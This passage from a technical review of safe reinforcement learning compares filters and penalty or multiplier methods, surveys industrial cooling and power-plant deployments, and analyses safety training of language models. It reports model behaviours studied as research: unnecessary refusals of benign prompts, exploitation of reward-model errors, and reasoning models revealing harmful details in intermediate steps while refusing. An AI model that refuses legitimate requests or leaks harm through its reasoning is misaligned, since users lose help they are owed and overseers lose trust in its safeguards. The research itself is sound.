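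Nobody can measure $\bar D$ without using the real machine, so SPiDR, like SOOPER, adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each step. SPiDR's penalty is a weight times how much several versions of the simulator differ in their predictions of the next state. Any algorithm for constrained problems can use the modified cost.

Yarden As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials). Their method, SPiDR, met the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. It also earned less reward on the car, which often overshot its target. On the Go1, a third method, RAMU, designed to be robust to model errors, followed the commands in only 12 per cent of its trials and fell in the rest, while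 SPiDR completed all of its trials without a fall.

Varying the simulator more was not a substitute for the added cost. When As and colleagues widened the range of the simulated car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy trained with domain randomisation still exceeded the limit in a more realistic simulator.

SPiDR's guarantee requires the weighted disagreement between simulator versions to be at least as large as the effect of the gap between simulation and reality. This can fail if all the versions share a mistake, because their predictions then match but are wrong. SPiDR did pass one test of this kind, in which the training simulator left out tyre forces that the test simulator included. For real machines, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting weight is too small, the first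 run may be unsafe.

### A cost signal that leaves something out

Suppose a cyclist is crossing between the car and the wall, and the designer's cost counts only collisions with the wall. Waiting one second for the cyclist lowers the return by about 10 units, while hitting the cyclist adds no cost, so the agent learns not to wait. Raising the penalty weight, even far above the threshold for safe behaviour, makes no difference because the weight multiplies a cost of zero. A Lagrange multiplier does not rise either, since the measured cost stays within the budget.

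A filter built on the same specification fails for the same reason. Its safe set contains every state from which the car can stop before the wall, including states where it is about to hit the cyclist. The induction argument is still valid, but it proves only that the car will not hit the wall.

An omission can also arise when the designer records the event correctly but the agent learns from a model of the cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a budget of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The unsafe event was missing from the model's data, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The agent chooses the unsafe action and the real cost is 1, so the multiplier rises, reaching 100 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1. But the agent multiplies it by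 a predicted cost of zero, so the unsafe action still looks better by 1. The designer can at least tell from the rising multiplier that something is wrong.

In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments with a quadrotor flying in three dimensions, the filter enforced limits on altitude and, in one task, yaw, but not on other quantities such as velocity. The filtered agents broke at least one limit on 6.3 per cent of steps when hovering and 12.6 per cent when following a path, about as often as an agent with no safety method. Agents with a penalty or a multiplier broke none, because their cost included every limit. Adding a limit to a cost signal is much easier than adding one to a filter, which needs a barrier function for each limit. A designer can therefore use a filter for the limits that have barrier functions and a multiplier for the rest.

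Even a complete cost signal may give the agent too little information. *AutoCost* (2023) found that constrained algorithms often failed to reach zero violations when the cost was 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. It searched automatically for additional costs that would help, and the useful ones gave the agent frequent signals about nearby hazards. When a cost is hard to write down, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers it from an evaluator's feedback on the agent's behaviour. This can reveal a hazard that the designer forgot, but only if the agent's behaviour exposes it and the evaluator notices.

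### Disturbed observations

An agent can also act unsafely because it receives wrong information about its state. If the car's sensor reads half a metre too far, the filter receives a distance of 10 metres when the true distance is 9.5. It again accepts braking at 0.44, and the car hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second even on a dry road. If the designer knows that the error never exceeds half a metre, the filter can subtract half a metre from every reading, which raises the smallest acceptable braking to 1.

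In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain that constrained policies are especially sensitive to such errors because the best permitted policy often uses its whole cost budget, so a mistake can push it over the limit.

The table shows how policies trained with PPO and a PID multiplier performed on simulated robots when small disturbances were added to the robots' observations. These disturbances were the ones that most increased the robot's expected reward. Each cell gives the reward and the cost per episode. The last two columns show policies trained with disturbances chosen to increase cost.

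| Task | Ordinary policy, undisturbed | Ordinary policy, disturbed | Trained with disturbances, undisturbed | Trained with disturbances, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561; 0.2 | 625; 184 | 506; 0 | 549; 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 346; 0 | 359; 79 | 263; 0 | 282; 13 |
| Ant, run | 703; 1.3 | 714; 121 | 615; 0 | 676; 5.3 |
| Car, circle | 447; 1.3 | 296; 89 | 270; 0 | 248; 9.0 |
| Drone, circle | 707; 4.6 | 122; 20 | 310; 0 | 251; 11 |
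| Ant, circle | 187; 4.5 | 232; 81 | 122; 1.2 | 108; 9.0 |

On four of the six tasks, the disturbed robots earned more reward than before while their costs rose sharply. An operator who monitored only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. Training with disturbances greatly reduced the costs on five tasks and roughly halved them on the sixth. It also reduced the reward earned without disturbances, by amounts ranging from 10 per cent for the running car to more than half for the circling drone.

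Liu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the extra cost, which shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The bound is of little practical use for disturbances of this size. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a disturbance of 0.05 and a policy whose action probabilities change by at most 1 per unit of disturbance, the bound exceeds 20,000, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

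Later studies differ on which defence works best. Liu and colleagues had little success with regularisation, which trains a policy to act almost the same when its observation changes slightly. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), regularisation reduced the cost caused by disturbances, while training with disturbances gave inconsistent protection. A policy may be robust only to disturbances like those it trained with. *TCRL* (2026) therefore estimates the worst cost when disturbances at successive steps are related, since an action that is safe now can lead to a vulnerable state later.

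These defences generally assume a limit on the size of the disturbance. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent has access to this limit or an upper bound on it while it learns. Changes to the content of an image can exceed the limit, and the method's claims do not cover those changes.

### Gradual and sudden loss of safety

Kushwaha and Biron tested a filter, a penalty and a multiplier under the same model error. They trained agents on simulated quadrotors, then changed the quadrotor's weight or added a constant downward force. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the quadrotor broke a limit that the filter was meant to enforce. Without these changes, the figure was at most 1 per cent for every method.

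| Task and change | Filter | Penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, follow a path, 5% heavier | 11 | 8 | 37 |
| Three dimensions, hover, 5% heavier | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Three dimensions, hover, 5% lighter | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Three dimensions, follow a path, 5% heavier | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Three dimensions, follow a path, downward force of 3% of weight | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The quadrotor's thrust could vary by only 10 per cent either side of the level needed to hover, so 5 per cent more weight used up half of the spare upward thrust. Replacing the filter's learned model with an accurate physics model of the original quadrotor did not help with the extra weight. The penalised agents also earned less reward in normal conditions, which suggests that they flew more cautiously and had more room for error.

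How suddenly safety is lost therefore depends on both the reserve and the error. If the tyres in the car example allow braking at 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car hits the wall at 1.1 metres per second, compared with 3.5 when they allow 4. The impact speed rises gradually with the error, but the guarantee of no collision already fails at 4.9. A limit on average cost tolerates small model errors better, because a slightly higher cost may still fit within the budget or exceed it only slightly. But the results with disturbed observations show that the cost can rise steeply when a policy has no slack.

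A designer who knows the bounds on an error can restore a guarantee by giving up some reward. Neither family offers any protection against a hazard the designer did not list, even if the designer is more cautious about the listed ones.

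## Which methods are used on real equipment?

The learned controllers that have been used longest on industrial equipment mostly cool buildings and data centres. They use methods from both families, usually with a conventional controller or human operator ready to take over. Researchers have also applied both families to power grids, but mostly in simulation. None of the main field projects compared the two families on the same production equipment, so their results cannot show which is safer.

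### Four documented projects

The race cars and drones in earlier sections were real machines, but researchers tested them only briefly. Four industrial projects are better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) reports work in a commercial data centre in China. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) covers Meta's own data centres. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2021) reports work on adjusting combustion in coal-fired power plants.

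| Project | Equipment | Time | Safety method | Data or model beforehand | Gain | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 cooling trials | Chiller plants at two sites | Three months each, on alternate days | Filter based on learned predictions | Less than a year of logs | 9% and 13% less energy | About as frequent as with the old controller |
| Chinese data centre | Air-cooling units in two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | Penalty, plus staying close to recorded actions | 15 and 20 months of logs | 14 to 21% less energy for the air-cooling units | None |
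| Meta | Airflow in one data-centre region | Pilot from 2021 | Training in a simulator | Physics simulator and logs | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | None reported |
| DeepThermal | Boilers in four power plants | Published tests of one to two hours | Lagrange multiplier, plus limits on simulated experience | One to two years of logs | Combustion efficiency up 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points | None reported |

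### A filter for chiller plants

In the 2022 trials, the agent chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the building managers to write down 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings. The program enforced the limits on settings by never proposing a setting outside them. Enforcing the sensor limits required predicting the readings, because a setting chosen now may make the water too warm ten minutes later.

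Ten neural networks therefore predicted the highest or lowest value that each restricted reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is their average prediction of the highest value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions and $u$ is the limit, an action passed the filter only if

$$\mu+\sigma\le u$$

Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. The filter accepts the action if $\sigma$ is 0.3 but rejects it if $\sigma$ is 0.5. The agent chose from up to 100,000 candidate actions, usually taking the one with the lowest predicted energy use after an allowance for uncertainty. It explored in 5 per cent of decisions by favouring promising actions with uncertain effects.

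Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the managers, even though a penalty would seem to suit their tolerance of small violations of the limits on readings. It was also impossible to guarantee that readings would stay within the limits, because future readings depend partly on the weather. The filter was a compromise that kept the readings within the limits only if the predictions were right.

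The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in its logs, and networks trained on those logs learned to ignore the settings altogether. The engineers chose the networks' inputs by hand and tested whether the predictions reproduced known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when demand is low. They eventually trained only on data that the agent had collected, although the old controller had left about ten times as much.

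Other safeguards did not depend on learning. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once in two hours and the agent's predictions did not reach that far ahead. If no candidate action passed the filter, or a violation exceeded a set tolerance, the building automatically went back to its old controller. Trane's operators and the researchers could turn the agent off at any time.

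The energy savings are fairly convincing, because the agent and the old controller ran on alternate days and the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The safety result is harder to interpret. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers relaxed several after finding that these limits ruled out reasonable actions.

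The agent's core algorithm resembled one Google had used in its data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two building trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's earlier system, which may have been a form of predictive control. Google's well-known claim of a 40 per cent reduction in cooling energy is also uncertain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

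### A penalty and recorded data for server rooms

In the Chinese data centre, the agent set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit. It learned entirely from logs, without a simulator. Zhan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for warm air in the aisles that supply the servers:

$$\beta\sum_n\ln\big(1+e^{T_n-25}\big)$$

Here $T_n$ is the temperature in °C at sensor $n$, 25 is the limit and $\beta$ is a weight. A sensor adds $0.13\beta$ to the penalty at 23 °C, $0.69\beta$ at 25 °C and $2.13\beta$ at 27 °C. Like a barrier term, the penalty starts below the limit, but it stays finite, so the constraint is soft. The algorithm also lowered the policy's score when its actions differed from the recorded ones, which came from a cautious conventional controller.

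The data centre's operator introduced the agent in stages. It first controlled four units in each room, then six, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Finally, it controlled all 10 or 11. The researchers also inspected the policy's outputs before connecting it to the equipment, and averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

The conventional controller also kept the aisles below 25 °C in a 14-day comparison, so the agent's advantage was in energy use, not safety. The published savings are based on the air-cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use. In one room, this share fell from 4.32 to 3.40 per cent, a reduction of 21 per cent, but the energy saved was less than 1 per cent of the servers' consumption. This reduction comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours of the conventional controller in May, although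 a comparison within two days in November also found a clear drop.

The penalty may not have contributed much to safety. The researchers multiplied its weight by 5 and by 10 on a small test installation. The temperature stayed within the limit each time, and energy use changed little. Staying close to the recorded actions may already have been enough to keep the agent safe.

### A simulator at Meta and human operators in power plants

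Meta's agent sets only the airflow target, one of three targets that the building's control system uses. Meta trained it offline because an agent that learned on the live system might overheat the servers. Starting from recorded conditions, the agent tries different airflows in a physics simulator, and the policy learns from those that earn the most reward. The simulator can also produce conditions that were not recorded. In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its existing data centres. Meta's project is the longest-running of the four, but Meta does not explain how the reward weighs temperature against energy, or whether a filter checks the agent's choices.

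DeepThermal combines the two families more explicitly. A Lagrange multiplier limits a weighted sum of costs for breaking limits on quantities such as temperature and internal pressure. Because the costs are summed, a smaller violation of one limit can offset a larger violation of another. The agent trains in a simulator learned from the logs. The algorithm discards simulated steps where the simulator's predictions are very sensitive to small changes in the input, and reduces the reward for steps unlike those in the logs.

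These restrictions affect what the agent learns from, but they do not check what happens in the plant, where human operators see the recommended settings on a screen and make the changes themselves. In one test, combustion efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent in about an hour. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. They only compared efficiency before and after the changes, so part of the gain could have had other causes. Such short tests also provide little evidence about safety over months of use.

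### Reports from 2026

More recent reports add little evidence about safety. *深度智控* (2026) is an interview in the Chinese business newspaper 经济参考报 with Li Hui, the founder of a company that sells AI control systems for factories and data centres. Li said that a 2021 test in an internet company's data centre improved efficiency by 22 to 28 per cent. The system combines physical models with AI, but the interview does not identify it as reinforcement learning or include a record of violations.

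Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* covers the 2026 launch of a product for water and wastewater plants. RLTune keeps learning while it works alongside the existing controls, so it has to explore safely on live equipment, as the 2022 cooling agent did. A record of its violations would therefore be more informative than the launch announcement.

### How the constraint affects the choice in power grids

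Power grids have several kinds of limits, and violations of some are more tolerable than violations of others. Voltage should normally stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value, but Su and colleagues note that operators may permit temporary excursions. A designer can therefore set a limit on total excursions. One study in their review measures how far each voltage lies outside the permitted band, so a voltage 6 per cent below nominal counts as 0.01 and one 20 per cent below counts as 0.15. The study uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

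Hard constraints are still more common for this task. Of the 17 voltage-control studies the review lists, 12 treat their constraints as hard. Most of these correct each proposed action before it takes effect. Su and colleagues consider this approach suitable for voltage control because the state of the grid clearly indicates how to adjust an action.

Batteries have a firmer limit, because a full battery cannot store more energy. One of the voltage-control studies uses a shield that replaces any action that would completely fill or empty a battery. This is relatively easy for a filter, because it can predict the next charge level from the current charge and the proposed power.

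Equipment wear builds up gradually, and a single extra switching operation rarely matters. Two of the voltage-control studies therefore include the cost of switching devices in the objective, so the agent can weigh it against energy losses. One of them enforces the voltage limits with a multiplier and the other with a filter, so a designer can treat wear as a soft constraint with either method. Wear can also have a hard limit, such as the two-hour rule for chillers, which is easy to enforce because it applies to the controller's own actions.

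Emergency load shedding is different because the grid may already be outside its normal limits when the agent starts to act. If no action can restore the voltage immediately, a filter that requires the next state to be within the normal band will reject every action. The important measures are how quickly the voltage recovers and how many customers lose power. Both load-shedding studies in the review's list of stability studies use soft constraints, one with the barrier reward described earlier and the other with a multiplier. A designer could make the recovery deadlines hard limits, but enforcing them with a filter would require a model of how the grid responds after a fault.

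Speed is another reason to avoid a complicated filter. Su and colleagues report that emergency control can require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds, which leaves little time to solve an optimisation problem at each step. This may help explain why 9 of the 16 stability studies use soft constraints, even though a loss of stability can cause a blackout.

None of the field cases in the review involves voltage control or load shedding. Su and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning has so far been used only on low-risk, small-scale systems. They recommend starting with microgrids and energy management in buildings before moving to regional grids.

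### Why the field results cannot rank the two families

The four projects had advantages that would make almost any learning method safer. Engineers had months or years of logs, and the equipment already had a working controller or experienced operators. The cooling agents also made decisions only every few minutes, which gave people time to notice a problem and intervene. These conditions may explain much of the safety record. Luo and colleagues could not measure what each of their safeguards contributed, because the trials were too short to compare versions of the agent.

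A system that runs for 2,000 hours without a violation could still average up to about 13 violations per year of continuous operation, at 95 per cent confidence, if violations occur independently and at a constant rate. The 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre include a 14-day run in which the agent controlled only four of the room's ten units.

There are few published cases, and failures may go unreported, since a company whose agent overheated a server room would have little reason to publish it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. Most of the evidence comes from people who benefit if the methods succeed. The company Global Data Solutions helped to fund the Chinese study and employed four of its authors, and Zhan and colleagues have since advertised jobs at an industrial AI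 start-up. This does not mean that their results are wrong.

Su and colleagues list several other field cases, including gas turbines, small data centres and an office-sized commercial building where heating and cooling costs fell by 54 per cent. They count them all as safe reinforcement learning because any deployed system must avoid violations. But they do not identify a particular safe-learning method for most of these cases, so the list provides little evidence about which methods work.

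Zhan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison on their test installation, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit. They tested each method for six hours at each of three server loads, with the temperature limit lowered to 22 °C. Two learned controllers, CCA and CQL, used less energy but let the air become too warm. CCA has no protection against overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. CQL lowers its estimates for such actions but still exceeded the limit. The researchers' own method never exceeded the limit. They could not repeat the full comparison in the production rooms because the other methods might not have been safe enough to run there.

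## How does the choice appear in training language models?

Safety training for language models mostly changes the objective. Developers train a second model to score harm, then subtract a weighted version of that score from the reward. Many also add a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which resembles a restriction on exploration. Neither technique gives the kind of guarantee a verified filter does, because nobody has an exact test for harmful text.

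In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which response in each pair they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

A harmful response during this training normally reaches only the scoring model, not a user. Exploration therefore needs less restriction than it does with a real car, and most research focuses on how safe the finished model is.

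### Safe RLHF

A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may be more helpful than a refusal but less safe, so a single preference score mixes two judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means the response is probably harmful, and a negative cost means it is probably harmless.

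They originally wanted the cost of every response to be zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this for all possible responses, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $d$ the budget. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of responses to their test prompts that people labelled harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale,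 they would prefer its responses about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the multiplier. Annotators' separate judgements of helpfulness and safety also contributed to the gain. When annotators gave only one overall preference, ordinary RLHF made the model more helpful but improved its safety much less.

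### The penalty on divergence

Most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the same KL divergence that CPO uses to limit each update, but measured from a fixed starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single response, it subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has made a response 100 times as likely, the deduction is 0.46.

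Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model from drifting too far and from exploiting errors in the reward model. Those errors are likely to be larger for responses unlike the ones that people compared. The penalty is therefore similar to the offline methods that keep a policy close to recorded actions. It has features of both families because it is a soft term in the objective and uses behaviour learned from earlier data to limit how far the policy moves.

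The penalty alone does not make a model safe. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmless and a harmful response, and the harmless one scores 2 points higher after subtracting the cost. The best policy under the penalty gives the harmful response with probability 12 per cent if $\beta=1$ and 1.8 per cent if $\beta=0.5$. The probability never reaches zero, for the same reason as with an entropy bonus. The reference model may also be unsafe, as Alpaca-7B was on more than half of the test prompts.

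Some methods omit the penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models in a learned simulation, sets $\beta$ to zero and instead limits the size of each update.

### Stricter limits than an average

In *Safe RLHF*, a language model can meet a cost budget of zero and still give harmful responses, because the cost model gives safe responses negative costs. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, which meets the budget even though the second response is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

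Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with $\max\{C,0\}$, so a very safe response no longer offsets a harmful one. The weight on this cost can only rise, up to a cap meant to keep training stable. They trained two models on the data from *Safe RLHF*. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
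| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The two judges scored responses to mostly different prompts, so the gap between the columns does not measure how much they disagree. GPT-4's ranking is stronger evidence than the cost model's, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. RePO's requirement covers every response in theory, but GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of its responses unsafe.

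Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the responses of the new model and the reference model by cost and compare them at each rank. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big\{0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which ranks matter most, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The formula adds up improvements but leaves out ranks where the new model is worse. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a model could lower the cost of its safest 60 per cent of responses by 20, raise the cost of its worst 5 per cent, and still pass with a score of 12. The theorem guarantees the full improvement only if no rank gets worse.

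They tested seven choices of weights on Qwen2.5-3B, using the BeaverTails dataset of human judgements. The cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92 per cent for the new method with equal weights and 97 per cent when it counted only the highest-cost responses. This last version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. Its advantage was small on prompts from a separate benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini judged its response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 25 per cent.

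Another approach keeps the average but requires stronger evidence that the model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then tests the finished model against an upper confidence bound. This allows for the chance that a limited sample of responses looks safer than the model is, but it does not correct mistakes in the cost model.

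### When the scorer misleads the multiplier

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows how a budget can fail because of such mistakes. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images and text, with separate 10 per cent budgets for harmful assistance and for refusals of legitimate requests. Another language model estimated both rates.

If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$, a multiplier with budget $\varepsilon$ steers the true rate towards $\varepsilon-b$. Here the scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the target was −6 per cent. Because a rate cannot be negative, the multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the model refused only about 2 per cent of legitimate requests. The resulting pressure not to refuse made the harm budget harder to meet. Han corrected the scorer's estimates with labels from a stronger model. The table gives averages over three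 training runs, measured on about 1,000 adversarial prompts.

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer | 4.8% |

The corrected budgets also raised unnecessary refusals from 1.3 to 4.0 per cent on 100 benign prompts, though the rate was at most 2 per cent on a set of 400. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in images, which the model had not seen in training, harmful responses fell from 28.9 to 12.8 per cent. This was still above the 10 per cent budget, which applied only to the training prompts.

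The learning algorithm can also cancel the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards to have the same spread. On a harmful prompt, the reward in Han's study is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. If two responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 with $\lambda=0$, and 0.2 and −1.4 with $\lambda=3$. After rescaling, they are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger multiplier has no effect. Han's main experiments and *SafeDojo* avoid this by rescaling reward and cost separately before combining them.

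### Does safety training lower reasoning ability?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that safety training can make these models worse at reasoning. They trained the model s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, while the other contained longer reasoning.

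| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short examples almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. The loss varied by model. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point with the longer examples, perhaps because those examples came from a related model.

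These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so they do not show that reinforcement learning has the same drawback. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods on the same safety prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 26 to 59 per cent and lowered the score on a graduate-level science test from 49.2 to 47.5. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate to 66 per cent, with a science score of 49.7. For Qwen3-8B, however, the science score fell slightly with reinforcement learning but not with supervised fine-tuning. The study's safety tests did not check whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

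Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, protect reasoning explicitly. At each update, they compute one direction that improves safety, $g_s$, and one that improves reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety direction:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-2,3)$, the corrected direction is $(0,3)$. A safety filter that uses projection makes a similar calculation, but here the projection changes the safety gradient to protect reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely small updates.

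With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Standard GRPO with a single safety reward lowered that average to 61.8. The projection was only one of several changes, and removing it lowered the scores on two of the tests by 2.5 and 1.2 points. The model also refused more benign prompts that resembled harmful ones, 22 per cent compared with 5 per cent before safety training. Without extra training on benign prompts, it refused 48 per cent.

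The loss of reasoning ability therefore depends heavily on the training method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports good trade-offs when a model learns from safety examples it generated itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies reduce the loss but a slight one remains.

### Why language models have no verified safe set

A language model's next state is trivial to predict because each action adds a token to the text, but failure is hard to identify. A car's designer can define a collision as zero distance to the wall, whereas whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning and on who uses it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such constraints are too complex and context-dependent to specify easily by hand, and presents a method for learning them from data. A filter based on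 a learned boundary could guarantee only that the text stays on the permitted side of that boundary.

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 86 per cent of test responses correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and 5 per cent of a model's responses are harmful. A filter using it would miss about one in seven harmful responses, and about three-quarters of the responses it blocked would be harmless. More data might improve the classifier, but the annotators' own agreement rate on safety was only 67 per cent.

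A refusal is the closest equivalent to a backup policy, since the model can refuse at any point. But it may come too late. Sun and colleagues warn that a reasoning model can reveal harmful details in its intermediate steps even when it refuses in its final answer.
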